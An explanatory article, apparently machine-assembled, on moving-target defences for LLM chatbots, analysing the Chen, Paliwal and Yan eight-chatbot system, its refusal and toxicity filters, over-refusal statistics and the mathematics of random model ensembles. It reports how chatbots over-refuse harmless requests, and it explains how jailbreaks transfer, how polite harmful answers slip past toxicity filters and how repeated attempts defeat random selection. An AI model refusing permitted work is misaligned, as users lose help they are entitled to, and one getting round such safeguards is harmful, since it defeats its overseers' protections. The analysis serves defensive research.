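# Moving-target defence for LLM chatbots: using several models to resist adversarial prompts while limiting refusals

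## What problem is the defence meant to solve?

Moving-target defence is a security method that keeps changing a system so that what an attacker learns about it soon stops being useful. Computer security researchers developed it for networks, servers and operating systems. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) applied it to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT. Their system sends each request to eight chatbots, discards unsafe and unresponsive answers, and returns one of the rest at random.

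Moving-target defence addresses two faults in chatbots. They may give a dangerous answer to someone who has found the right wording, and they may refuse an innocent user whose wording only looks dangerous. Both faults stem from how developers train models to refuse.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, a step known as fine-tuning. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and developers usually mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as a weighted sum:

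loss = α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value shifts training from staying useful toward refusing. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

OpenAI long trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) showed how brittle this was. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question in full, then refused a request for the same information in more openly malicious wording. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A model trained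 this way can offer general guidance and leave out the operational detail. This makes refusals harder to count, because many answers now fall between a refusal and full help.

### Jailbreaks and the people who write them

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an attack as transforming a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the purpose of the original request. A person or another model judges this by comparing the response with the original request, since the rewritten prompt may hide what the attacker wanted. Most of the methods that *SoK* surveys require only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

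The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, that yield a harmful answer. The choice of unit can change the result greatly. If an attacker has ten harmful goals, makes ten attempts at each, and succeeds once per goal, the rate is 10% by attempt and 100% by goal.

Some jailbreaks work on models other than the one they were made for, which researchers call transfer. Chen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Andy Zou and others, who used transfer to attack commercial chatbots. Transfer is the main worry for a defence that relies on several models, because if one prompt defeats every model in the pool (the models the system can draw its answer from), it makes no difference which one replies.

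How much the attacker knows also matters. A fixed attack uses the same prompt, or list of prompts, against every defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who can watch a chatbot's replies, including refusals, revise their prompts in response, and practise on a substitute model. Against a pool of models, an adaptive attacker would look for wording that works on many of them at once, or for harmful answers that the system's safety check fails to recognise. A defence that stops every prompt on an old list may succeed only because nobody designed those prompts to defeat it.

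### Why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives "Where can I shoot a good photo?" as an example of a harmless request containing a dangerous-sounding word. A model that declines to answer it is over-refusing. Over-refusal differs from the refusal rate, which is the share of all requests, harmful or harmless, that a system declines. Developers want a high refusal rate on harmful requests, so the figure means little unless we know which requests it covers.

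Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to what they call refusal triggers. A harmful training example, such as a request for help with a fake testimonial video, also contains harmless material, such as the phrase "can you help me" and the act of making a video. Training teaches the model to associate refusal with all of it. To test this, they took the harmful intent out of their training requests and gave the harmless versions to a Llama 3 model whose earlier safety training had been removed. The model refused 3.63% of these requests before fine-tuning and all of them after training on refusals alone. With 80% of the training weight on harmless examples, it still refused 71.37%. It refused loose paraphrases of the same requests less often (45.38%), as one would expect if the refusals depend on resemblance to the training data.

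The spillover can reach requests unrelated to danger. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with a general-purpose set of harmless examples, attack success on one test fell from 80% to 0%, but refusals of school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 95.75%. With harmless examples built from the triggers themselves, the model refused only 0.99% of the mathematics problems and attack success was 3%, although it still refused 59.21% of a harder set of harmless requests. These results come from small models in a laboratory, and both rates were measured by searching replies for stock refusal phrases, so an evasive or useless reply to a harmful request counts as a successful attack.

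Another partial remedy is to change the refusals used in training. Kim and Kim found that the stock refusal sentence in the training data encourages a model to rely on surface cues, and that training only on the explanations for refusing reduced false refusals at a similar level of safety. Training models to reason before they answer helps less than one might hope. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports that the reasoning of several open models was often a "rubber stamp" for an outcome already settled.

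Commercial developers still trade some refusals of benign requests for greater safety. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 and acknowledged that they would block some benign uses. The size of this trade-off varies, though. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

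The argument for using a pool of models is that they err in different directions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance separately in 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful ones. A defence could try to combine their strengths by using the cautious model's reply to dangerous requests and the permissive model's reply to the rest.

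In the same data, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both over-refusal (0.80%) and harmful compliance (0.16%). A service that already has such a model may gain nothing by mixing in weaker ones, so the fair comparison for any pool is its best single model, the one that would do best if it answered every request. The benchmark prompts were fixed, so the figures do not show how well any of these models would resist an adaptive attacker.

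### Moving-target defence in computer security

A conventional computer system stays much the same from day to day, which gives an attacker time to study it. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes the remedy as continually switching between configurations at random, so that what the attacker has learned is out of date by the time of the attack. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to 1970s work on fault tolerance, including n-version programming, in which several independently written programs do the same job. Research under the name "moving-target defence" grew quickly after 2009, when a United States government research programme promoted the concept. The designer of such a defence must decide what moves, how it moves and when.

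Randomised memory layout is the standard example of a moving-target defence. Hamlet and Lamb (2016), in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, named it as the most notable of the few in wide use. A running program keeps its code and data at numbered addresses in memory. Certain programming errors allow an attacker to overwrite part of that memory and divert the program to code that is useful to the attacker, but the attacker must know that code's address. To randomise the layout, the operating system adds a random offset to the starting address of each large memory area when it loads the program. An attack that reuses an address from an earlier run will then divert the program to the wrong place and most likely crash it.

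The protection this gives depends on the number of possible layouts. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight calculate in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that if the secret offset has N random bits, a single blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^N. One Linux version had only 16 such bits for the relevant memory area, or 65,536 possibilities, and researchers broke into a web server by trying them in 216 seconds on average.

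Ordinary layout randomisation happens once, when the program loads. A moving-target version repeats it while the program runs, but Evans and colleagues argue that this often adds less protection than people expect. An attacker facing a fixed layout can rule out each wrong guess and needs about 32,768 tries on average. If the layout changes after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out and the average rises to 65,536, so repeating the randomisation at most doubles the attacker's work.

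Changing the target repeatedly helps more when the attacker must collect a secret piece by piece. Evans and colleagues describe a four-byte key that an attacker can uncover one byte at a time. If the key never changes, this takes at most 1,024 probes (4 × 256). If it changes after every four probes, the attacker is very unlikely to succeed, but if it changes only every 50 or 100 probes, the chance of success soon passes 90%. Changing the target more often does not help against an attack that does not depend on the part that changes.

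Variety can even work against the defender. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) consider an application that migrates among several platforms. Migration makes the attacker's task harder if they have to compromise every platform, for instance to keep a service down continuously, but easier if brief control of any one platform is enough, because they can then exploit a flaw in any of them.

In a chatbot, the moving part is the model that answers the user, and it can change with every request. An attacker therefore can't be sure that the next reply will come from the model on which the jailbreak worked. However, the models themselves stay the same, and an attacker may be able to study each one separately. The number of possibilities is also tiny by the standards of computer security. Cho and colleagues say it should be vast to rule out brute-force guessing, but a uniform choice among eight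 models provides only three random bits. Attackers also often need only one harmful answer, which puts chatbots closer to the less favourable of the two cases for defenders that Okhravi and colleagues describe.

### Four designs that are easy to confuse

Several quite different systems send requests to more than one model, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

In the design by Chen and colleagues, every model in the pool answers the prompt. A filter discards answers judged unsafe or unresponsive, and the system picks one of the remaining answers at random. Each prompt therefore requires running every model.

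The system can send each request to one model, chosen at random before any model has answered, and run only that model. Okhravi and colleagues describe a closely related design from 2009, which kept a set of web servers with different software and assigned each incoming request to one at random.

A router can choose which model answers a request based on the request's content. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's account of one such arrangement, in which requests that its classifiers flag on topics such as cybersecurity go from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. This routing can follow fixed rules. Sengupta and colleagues hold that a moving-target defence must be random, because an attacker can learn a predictable pattern over time, so a router with fixed rules doesn't meet their definition.

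One defence is to return only an answer that several models agree on. If too few agree, the system returns no answer. The counterpart in computer security is the N-variant system, which Evans and colleagues describe. Several variants of a program receive the same input, and any divergence in their behaviour signals a possible attack. Language models are harder to compare because two of them will word the same correct answer differently. Chen and colleagues also doubted that the older approach would suit chatbots, because many of the answers may be harmful or may be refusals.

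A small example shows how the four differ. A pool of three models receives two requests. One is a jailbreak that works on one model but is refused by the other two. The other is a harmless question that one model answers well and two refuse. In this example, the filter always recognises a refusal, and two matching answers count as agreement.

| Design | Jailbreak that defeats one model of three | Harmless question that two models of three refuse |
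|---|---|---|
| Ask all, filter, pick at random | Harmful answer if the filter misses it; otherwise no answer | Helpful answer, if the filter passes it |
| One random model | Harmful answer one time in three | Refusal two times in three |
| Choose by content | Depends on the router's choice | Depends on the router's choice |
| Return what models agree on | Refusal | Refusal |

In the top row, the random draw gives no protection against the jailbreak. The filter rejects both refusals as unresponsive, so if the harmful answer passes the filter, it is the only candidate left and the system always returns it. If the system instead picked one model at random and used no filter, the random draw would be the only protection the pool added.

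## How does the eight-chatbot system work, and what did its test show?

Chen and colleagues built their system on chatbots that other companies ran. The system only sends requests and reads the replies, so it doesn't require retraining the models or access to their inner workings. ACM (2023) published the paper in the proceedings of its tenth workshop on moving-target defence.

Four of the eight chatbots in the pool are copies of Meta's Llama 2, which limits the pool's variety. The others are ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Google Bard and a chatbot listed only as "Anthropic". Three of the Llama 2 copies ran on the hosting service Hugging Face and had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The fourth was another copy of the 7-billion version, hosted by Perplexity.

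Once all eight models have replied, the system gives each reply, or candidate answer, a score:

score = quality − α × toxicity

Only answers that score above a threshold, t, enter the random draw.

The factor α sets how heavily toxicity counts against an answer. Chen and colleagues do not give the values they used for α or t, so nobody can rebuild the system exactly from the paper.

### How the system measures quality

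The quality score combines a test for refusals with a test of whether the answer fits the question. To build the refusal test, Chen and colleagues labelled chatbot answers by hand, with 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for a refusal, and trained a simple classifier on the labels.

The classifier looks only at words and short runs of words, called n-grams. It gives each one a weight known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its standard form is:

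weight = frequency in this answer × log(number of answers ÷ number of answers containing it)

A phrase gets a high weight if it is common in this answer but rare elsewhere, and a weight of zero if it occurs in every answer, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

A naive Bayes classifier then estimates whether these phrases are more typical of refusals or of helpful answers. For each class, it multiplies the share of training answers in that class by the probability of each phrase appearing there, then chooses the class with the larger product. An apology followed by "I cannot" would push the result strongly towards refusal. The method is called "naive" because it treats each phrase as independent of the others, which is untrue of language but often works well enough.

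Chen and colleagues report that the classifier found 100% of the refusals in their test. They do not report how often it mistook a helpful answer for a refusal, or whether they tested it on answers it hadn't been trained on. They also trained it on answers from chatbots that mostly refused in stock phrases. OpenAI now trains its models to withhold the dangerous detail and help with the rest, and such an answer is neither clearly a refusal nor clearly a helpful answer.

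The test of fit uses BERT, an earlier language model from Google that converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, reflecting the meaning of its words in context. The system computes one vector for the question (q) and one for the answer (a), then measures the angle between them:

similarity = (q · a) ÷ (|q| × |a|)

This quantity, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It should be low for a fluent answer about the wrong subject, but it can't separate safe answers from dangerous ones. An answer that supplies dangerous instructions to someone who asked for them is on topic and should score well. Both parts of the quality score therefore favour a model that has complied with a harmful request, and only the toxicity term counts against it.

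### One request worked through

Suppose a jailbreak asks for dangerous instructions and the eight models respond differently. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they combine the two quality measures, so this example multiplies them. It also sets α to 1 and t to 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate answer | Refusal test | Similarity | Quality | Toxicity | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
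| Three refusals (each) | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | No |
| Safe general answer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Safe answer about the risks | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Answer on another subject | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | No |
| Harmful answer, abusive wording | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | No |
| Harmful answer, polite wording | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes |

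Three answers pass, and one of them is harmful. If the system is equally likely to pick each answer, the user has a one-in-three chance of receiving the harmful one.

Changing the settings doesn't solve this. The polite harmful answer has the same toxicity score as the two safe ones, so a higher α lowers all three equally. A higher threshold would remove the safe answers first, because the harmful one fits the question better. The system needs a toxicity measure that detects dangerous content in polite language.

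Chen and colleagues also do not say what the algorithm should do if no answer scores above t, which would leave the last step with an empty set to choose from. This would happen whenever all eight models correctly refused a plainly harmful request, because the system would discard all eight refusals. A working service could return no answer, which would bring back some of the refusals the system was meant to remove, or it could lower the threshold and try again, which might let a harmful answer through.

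### The toxicity score and the end of the Perspective API

The system measures toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores a piece of text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help publishers and platforms moderate comments, and researchers adopted it widely.

As of early December 2026, the service is still running, but it will operate only until 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Anyone building the eight-chatbot system now needs a different toxicity measure, and the 2023 results would not automatically apply to the rebuilt version.

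Perspective was an odd choice for stopping jailbreaks because none of its categories covers calm, well-organised instructions for doing something dangerous. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as those so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably leave the conversation. The service can also score text for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

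*ExpGuard* (2026) compared moderation tools on harmful prompts and answers in specialised fields, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of a tool's warnings that are correct with the share of harmful items it catches, and a perfect score is 100%. Perspective caught almost nothing, with F1 scores between 0% and 2%. Llama Guard, a guard model (a model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe), did better on the same material but was still far from reliable, scoring between 23.7% and 66.3%.

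Long answers are a further problem. In *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 or 90 English words, and they reported this to Google as a bug. Chatbots often write several paragraphs, so the score may reflect little more than the introduction.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, note that a score does not correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment streams. The chatbot system's operator therefore has no obvious value to choose for α, and would have to find one by trial on labelled answers, then check it again whenever the scores changed.

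Perspective's scores did change, sometimes without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used a later version of the service to rescore a public collection of text snippets with published Perspective scores. About 10,000 snippets moved from toxic to non-toxic, and about 200 moved the other way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the number of toxic snippets fell by 49%. A chatbot service with a fixed threshold could therefore start passing different answers even if its operator had changed nothing.

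Some errors would also cause needless refusals. Jigsaw's own early evaluations found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people said they were gay. Hartmann and colleagues cite later work showing that it disproportionately flags LGBTQ content and African-American English. A filter built on these scores might discard good answers on such subjects. It could also miss abuse in other languages. One Hindi insult scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

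A guard model such as Llama Guard would suit this purpose better than Perspective, because its operator can give it a written policy that covers dangerous instructions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, so that the same text gets the same score later. They also warn that the policy becomes part of the measurement and that few people track changes to it.

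### What happened in the test

Chen and colleagues sent four adversarial prompts to each of the eight models. Three of the prompts contain the same request for a plan to destroy humanity, each with different text added to get past safety training. The fourth is a word puzzle. The researchers labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, malicious (harmful or inappropriate), or instructive (useful and coherent).

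The results are percentages for each prompt. Each of the eight models gave one answer per prompt, so every 12.5% corresponds to one answer. The last column shows the probability that a randomly chosen answer would be harmful if the system removed every refusal but didn't check for toxicity.

| Prompt | Harmful answers | Refusals | Useful answers | Harmful share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
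| 1 | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 of 8 (0%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 8 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 4 of 8 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 4 of 8 | 43% |
| All four | 5 of 32 (15.6%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 15 of 32 | 22% on average |

The combined system scored 0% for both attack success and refusals. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe this as a fall in attack success from 37.5% to 0% and in refusals from 50% to 0%. Each starting figure comes from the prompt with the highest rate on that measure. Across all four prompts, the individual models on average gave harmful answers 15.6% of the time and refused 37.5% of the time.

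Every prompt received at least three useful answers. With a filter that made no mistakes, the combined system would therefore have scored 0% on both measures, whichever useful answer it picked at random.

The test doesn't show that the filter was that good, though. Suppose that it caught every refusal and missed every harmful answer. The chance of still getting through one run of all four prompts without returning anything harmful would be:

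0.75 × 1 × 0.80 × 0.57 ≈ 0.34

A system with no working toxicity check would thus produce the published result about one time in three. The absence of refusals is better evidence that the refusal detector worked, because a system that picked one of the eight answers at random, with no filter, would return four useful answers in a row only about 5% of the time.

### How much four prompts can establish

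The combined system's attack success rate of 0% is based on only four prompts. If the true rate were 53%, the system would give no harmful answers to four independent prompts about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual one-sided 95% bound, the result is compatible with any true rate up to about 53%. The same calculation applies to the refusal rate.

Testing 59 prompts without a failure would bring the bound below 5%, and 299 such prompts would bring it below 1%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent examples of the attacks a service might face. Three of the four prompts in this test contain the same request, so they provide less information than four unrelated ones would.

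Chen and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each prompt. Repeated runs would show whether the random draw sometimes picked a harmful answer, but no number of runs on these four prompts would show how the system handles other prompts.

The word puzzle is also a problem because it contains some alarming words but, once solved, asks a nonsensical and harmless question. It produced three of the five malicious answers, and the 37.5% figure in the abstract is based on it. Xu and colleagues use a definition in which an attack must fulfil the purpose of an originally harmful request, so it is hard to see what success on this prompt would mean. Without the puzzle, the models gave two malicious answers in 24, or 8.3%.

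Eleven of the 12 refusals were responses to a request for a plan to destroy humanity. Safety training is meant to make chatbots decline such requests, so these were not over-refusals. Only the refusal of the word puzzle might count as one. A chatbot can sometimes do better than a flat refusal, for example by explaining why it won't help and offering something safe, and 11 of the 24 answers to the harmful request earned the "instructive" label. But we can't conclude from a drop in refusals of harmful requests that the system would be more useful to innocent people. To test that, Chen and colleagues would have needed to send it more harmless requests, including some that look dangerous. The puzzle was the only harmless request they sent.

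The paper also does not compare the system with the best single model in its pool, or report results for each model. The models gave five harmful answers in total, which can have come from at most five models, so at least three of the eight gave none and matched the combined system's 0% attack success rate on their own. The published figures do not show whether any of those three also avoided refusing. Every prompt received at least three useful answers, so one model could have given a useful answer to all four prompts, in which case the other seven added nothing.

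Finally, the test used prompts from existing work on fooling individual models. None was designed to defeat the combined system, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to elicit a harmful answer that scores well on quality and low on toxicity.

Later accounts omit some of these weaknesses. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that moving-target defence "significantly reduces" both attack success and refusals. Their survey, since updated to cover research through 2026, mentions the computing power required and the risk of duplicate answers, but not how many prompts such a result is based on.

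Chen and colleagues were more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They called for tests on more commercial models and more adversarial prompts, and raised concerns about the computing power required and the possibility that different models would produce the same answer. Their contribution was a new way of using existing chatbots. They describe their system as the first to apply moving-target defence to commercial language models, and they designed one selection step to address both harmful answers and unhelpful refusals. The results of many safety tests at the time included only the attack success rate, which a model can reduce to zero by refusing everything.

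### What each answer costs

The system generates eight answers for every one it returns. If all eight models had the same price, each reply would cost eight times as much as a reply from one model, not counting the cost of scoring. Chen and colleagues plotted how long the models took and suggested that a later version could consider speed when choosing among them.

If the service queries the models one after another, as the published algorithm does, the user waits for the sum of all eight response times. Querying them at the same time cuts the wait to that of the slowest model, which can still be long. If each model independently takes more than ten seconds on 5% of requests, at least one of the eight will do so on 34% of them (1 − 0.95⁸). The service also can't show the answer as the model writes it, because the system scores complete answers.

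The service could get the same protection with fewer generated answers by contacting the models in random order and stopping at the first answer that passes. This works because each answer's score depends only on the request and the answer itself. Every passing answer has the same chance of coming first, so the user would receive each one exactly as often as under the original method. If k of the eight answers would pass, the service needs to generate 9 ÷ (k + 1) of them on average. That average is 2.25 when three would pass and 1.8 when four would, matching the numbers of useful answers in the 2023 test. If none would pass, the service still has to generate all eight.

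Two of the three researchers later co-wrote *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024), which cites the expense of running and training multiple models and proposes changing the settings of one model instead. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of options with different probabilities. The *FlexLLM* defence randomly varies the settings that control how often the model picks a less likely option. It also varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's request.

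Their aim also changed. The 2023 test counted a refusal against the system even if the request was harmful, whereas the stated goal of *FlexLLM* is to make the model refuse jailbreaks.

The second test was much larger, covering five models with about 7 billion parameters each and four kinds of attack, three of which used 50 harmful requests each. On an uncensored version of Llama 2, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 33% to 15%. The other four models had less room for improvement because their average rates without the defence were 9%, 3%, 0% and 0%. Chen, Guo and Yan also measured how natural the answers were and how long they took to generate, but not how often the defence made a model refuse a harmless request.

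## Does choosing a model at random make attacks harder?

The eight-chatbot system is a moving-target defence because it chooses models at random. The effect of random choice is easiest to see in a simpler service without the filter, which picks one model at random for each message and returns whatever that model writes.

### Why a random mix can't beat the best model on a fixed list of attacks

Suppose an attacker sends a fixed list of jailbreaks, and model i gives a harmful answer to a share rᵢ of them. If the service picks model i with probability wᵢ, its expected attack success rate, counted by attempt, is:

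success rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

When a model is chosen at random, the overall rate of harmful answers is a weighted average of the models' own rates, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If seven models give harmful answers to 2% of the jailbreaks and the eighth to 50%, an equal mix gives harmful answers to 8%, which is worse than using any one of the seven alone.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) applies this argument to systems that choose among models for safety. Expected harm is linear in the probabilities of choosing each model, so no fixed mix has lower expected harm than the best single model.

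Choosing a model at random also averages the models' over-refusal rates. Based on figures from Al Hasan and Biswas, a service that chose with equal probability between the cautious Llama-3-8B and the permissive DeepSeek-R1-7B would refuse 5.7% of harmless prompts and answer 15% of harmful ones unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B alone did better on both measures. To combine the two models' strengths, a service has to examine the requests or the answers, which random choice does not do.

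### When the attacker must commit to one prompt

The averaging argument depends on the list of jailbreaks staying the same whatever the defence. A determined attacker would choose a prompt to suit the target, and then choosing the model at random can help. Suppose each of the eight models has its own jailbreak, which always works on that model and never on the other seven. An attacker who knows which model is answering succeeds every time. If the service picks the model at random, the attacker has to choose a prompt without knowing which model will receive it, and succeeds with probability 1/8. Each prompt's success rate is still an average over the pool, but no single model resists all eight prompts.

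This advantage depends on hiding which model answers. Bhatti and Vaddina distinguish an attacker who must use one attack against the whole pool from one who can tailor it to a known model. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. GPT-5.4 showed that it had detected the injection 19.6 percentage points less often when the attack was tailored to it. A chatbot service may struggle to hide which model is answering if its models have recognisable styles or give their names when asked.

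Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, tested random choice among image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier gets it wrong. The researchers trained three networks to read handwritten digits and built an attack for each: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). The table shows the percentage of pictures that each network misread under each attack. The last two rows are averages of the first three.

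| Who classifies the picture | Attack on CNN | Attack on MLP | Attack on HRNN | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88 | 52 | 25 | 88 |
| MLP | 64 | 98 | 62 | 98 |
| HRNN | 64 | 76 | 90 | 90 |
| Random, equal chances | 72 | 75 | 59 | 75 |
| Random, tuned chances | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The tuned mix uses the CNN 27% of the time, the MLP 6% and the HRNN 67%. To find these weights, the researchers modelled a game in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker, who knows them, picks the most damaging attack. With the right weights, all three attacks are equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

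Random choice lowered the worst case from 88% for the best single network to 71%. It would have fallen to about a third if each attack had worked only on its own network. Sengupta and colleagues call this property "differential immunity" and measure it for each attack from its highest and lowest success rates across the networks:

immunity = (highest − lowest + 1) ÷ (highest + 1)

The pool's score is the lowest value for any attack. Here that is 0.29, for the attack aimed at the CNN, because it succeeded 88% of the time on the CNN and still 64% of the time on each of the other two. A pool of six larger networks that classify photographs scored 0.34. Under attack, the tuned mix of those six, which never used two of them, classified 42% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

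Choosing among several networks with equal chances can do worse than using one good network. The researchers retrained the three digit-recognition networks on attacked pictures, which made them much harder to fool, and added a stronger attack. The CNN's worst case was then 20%, compared with 23% for an equal mix of all three. By the published figures, using the CNN 60% of the time and the MLP 40% would have lowered the worst case to 16%. (*MTDeep* gives about 24% for the tuned mix in its text, but that figure fits the equal mix.) These differences are uncertain because the stronger attack was run on only 20 pictures.

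Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers beats the better one. Their proof depends only on which attacks work on which models, so it carries over to chatbots if each prompt either always works on a model or never does. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of harmful goals for which an attacker can find a jailbreak against each model. Let d be the share for which the attacker can jailbreak either model, but no single prompt works on both. Random choice helps only if:

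d > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mix then uses each model half the time, and the attacker's success rate is (η₁ + η₂ − d) ÷ 2. Otherwise the service should use the better model alone.

For example, suppose an attacker can jailbreak one model for 40% of goals and the other for 50%. If d is 30%, a coin toss between them lowers the attacker's success rate to 30%. If d is only 5%, the coin toss gives 42.5%, which is worse than the 40% from using the first model alone.

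Dbouk and Shanbhag also found a lower limit on the attack success rate for any random mix of models from a larger pool. The limit is the smallest number obtained by dividing each model's attack success rate by its rank, with the safest model ranked first. For eight models that an attacker can always jailbreak, the limit is 1/8, as in the earlier example. If the safest model fails on only 10% of goals and the attacker can always jailbreak the other seven, the limit is 10%, so mixing can't help. Such a pool would need more than ten models to have any chance of improving on the safest one.

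In practice, the gain can be much smaller than the limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small image classifiers to fail on different attacks and chose among them at random. This reduced the share of images misclassified under attack from 58% to 53%, while the lowest possible share for five classifiers as good as the first would be about 12%. They attribute the small gain to attacks transferring between the models.

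A random defence can look better than it is when tested with a weak attack. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that for any classifier without randomness, some random mix of classifiers does better in the worst case, and proposed a way to build one. Dbouk and Shanbhag broke that defence with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). They pointed out that some attack algorithms can miss a change to the input that would fool the mix. Their later theorem also explained the failure, since the proposed mix combined a fairly robust classifier with one that attackers could always fool.

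### What happens when the attacker tries again

A chance of 1/8 per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If the service makes a new draw each time, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (7/8)^N

The attacker's first attempt fails with probability 7/8. The chances of failure multiply, so the first n attempts all fail with probability (7/8)ⁿ. On average, the attacker needs eight attempts to succeed.

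| Attempts | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt defeats 1 model of 8, new draw each time | 12.5% | 33% | 66% | 93% |
| Prompt defeats 2 models of 8, new draw each time | 25% | 58% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Prompt defeats 4 models of 8, new draw each time | 50% | 88% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Prompt defeats 1 model of 8, first draw kept | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The full eight-chatbot system has the same weakness, because it picks at random from the answers that pass its filter on every attempt. In the previous section's example, one of the three answers that passed was harmful. If the models answered the same way each time, an attacker would have a 96% chance of receiving the harmful answer within eight attempts.

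*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this problem the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The paper compares a defence that makes a new random draw for every input with one that draws once and keeps the result.

Suppose a defence that makes a new random draw each time handles a particular input correctly with probability p. It handles that input correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. A defence that draws only once, from the same set of possibilities, either succeeds every time or fails every time, so before the draw its chance of succeeding every time is p. Since p^N is smaller than p whenever p lies between 0 and 1 and N is more than 1, the defence that keeps drawing is less safe on average.

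The published proof states this for each input separately, which is slightly too strong. If the single draw is bad for some input, the fixed defence fails on that input every time, while the random one may still get it right. The result does hold on average over inputs, which is enough for the argument.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common classification. They compared it with a fixed version that uses the same noise patterns every time. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and worked out how often an attacker who resubmitted the same picture would eventually cause an error. As the number of attempts rose, the random version's accuracy fell while the fixed version's stayed level. This was true even with 100 noisy copies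 per decision, as in the original defence.

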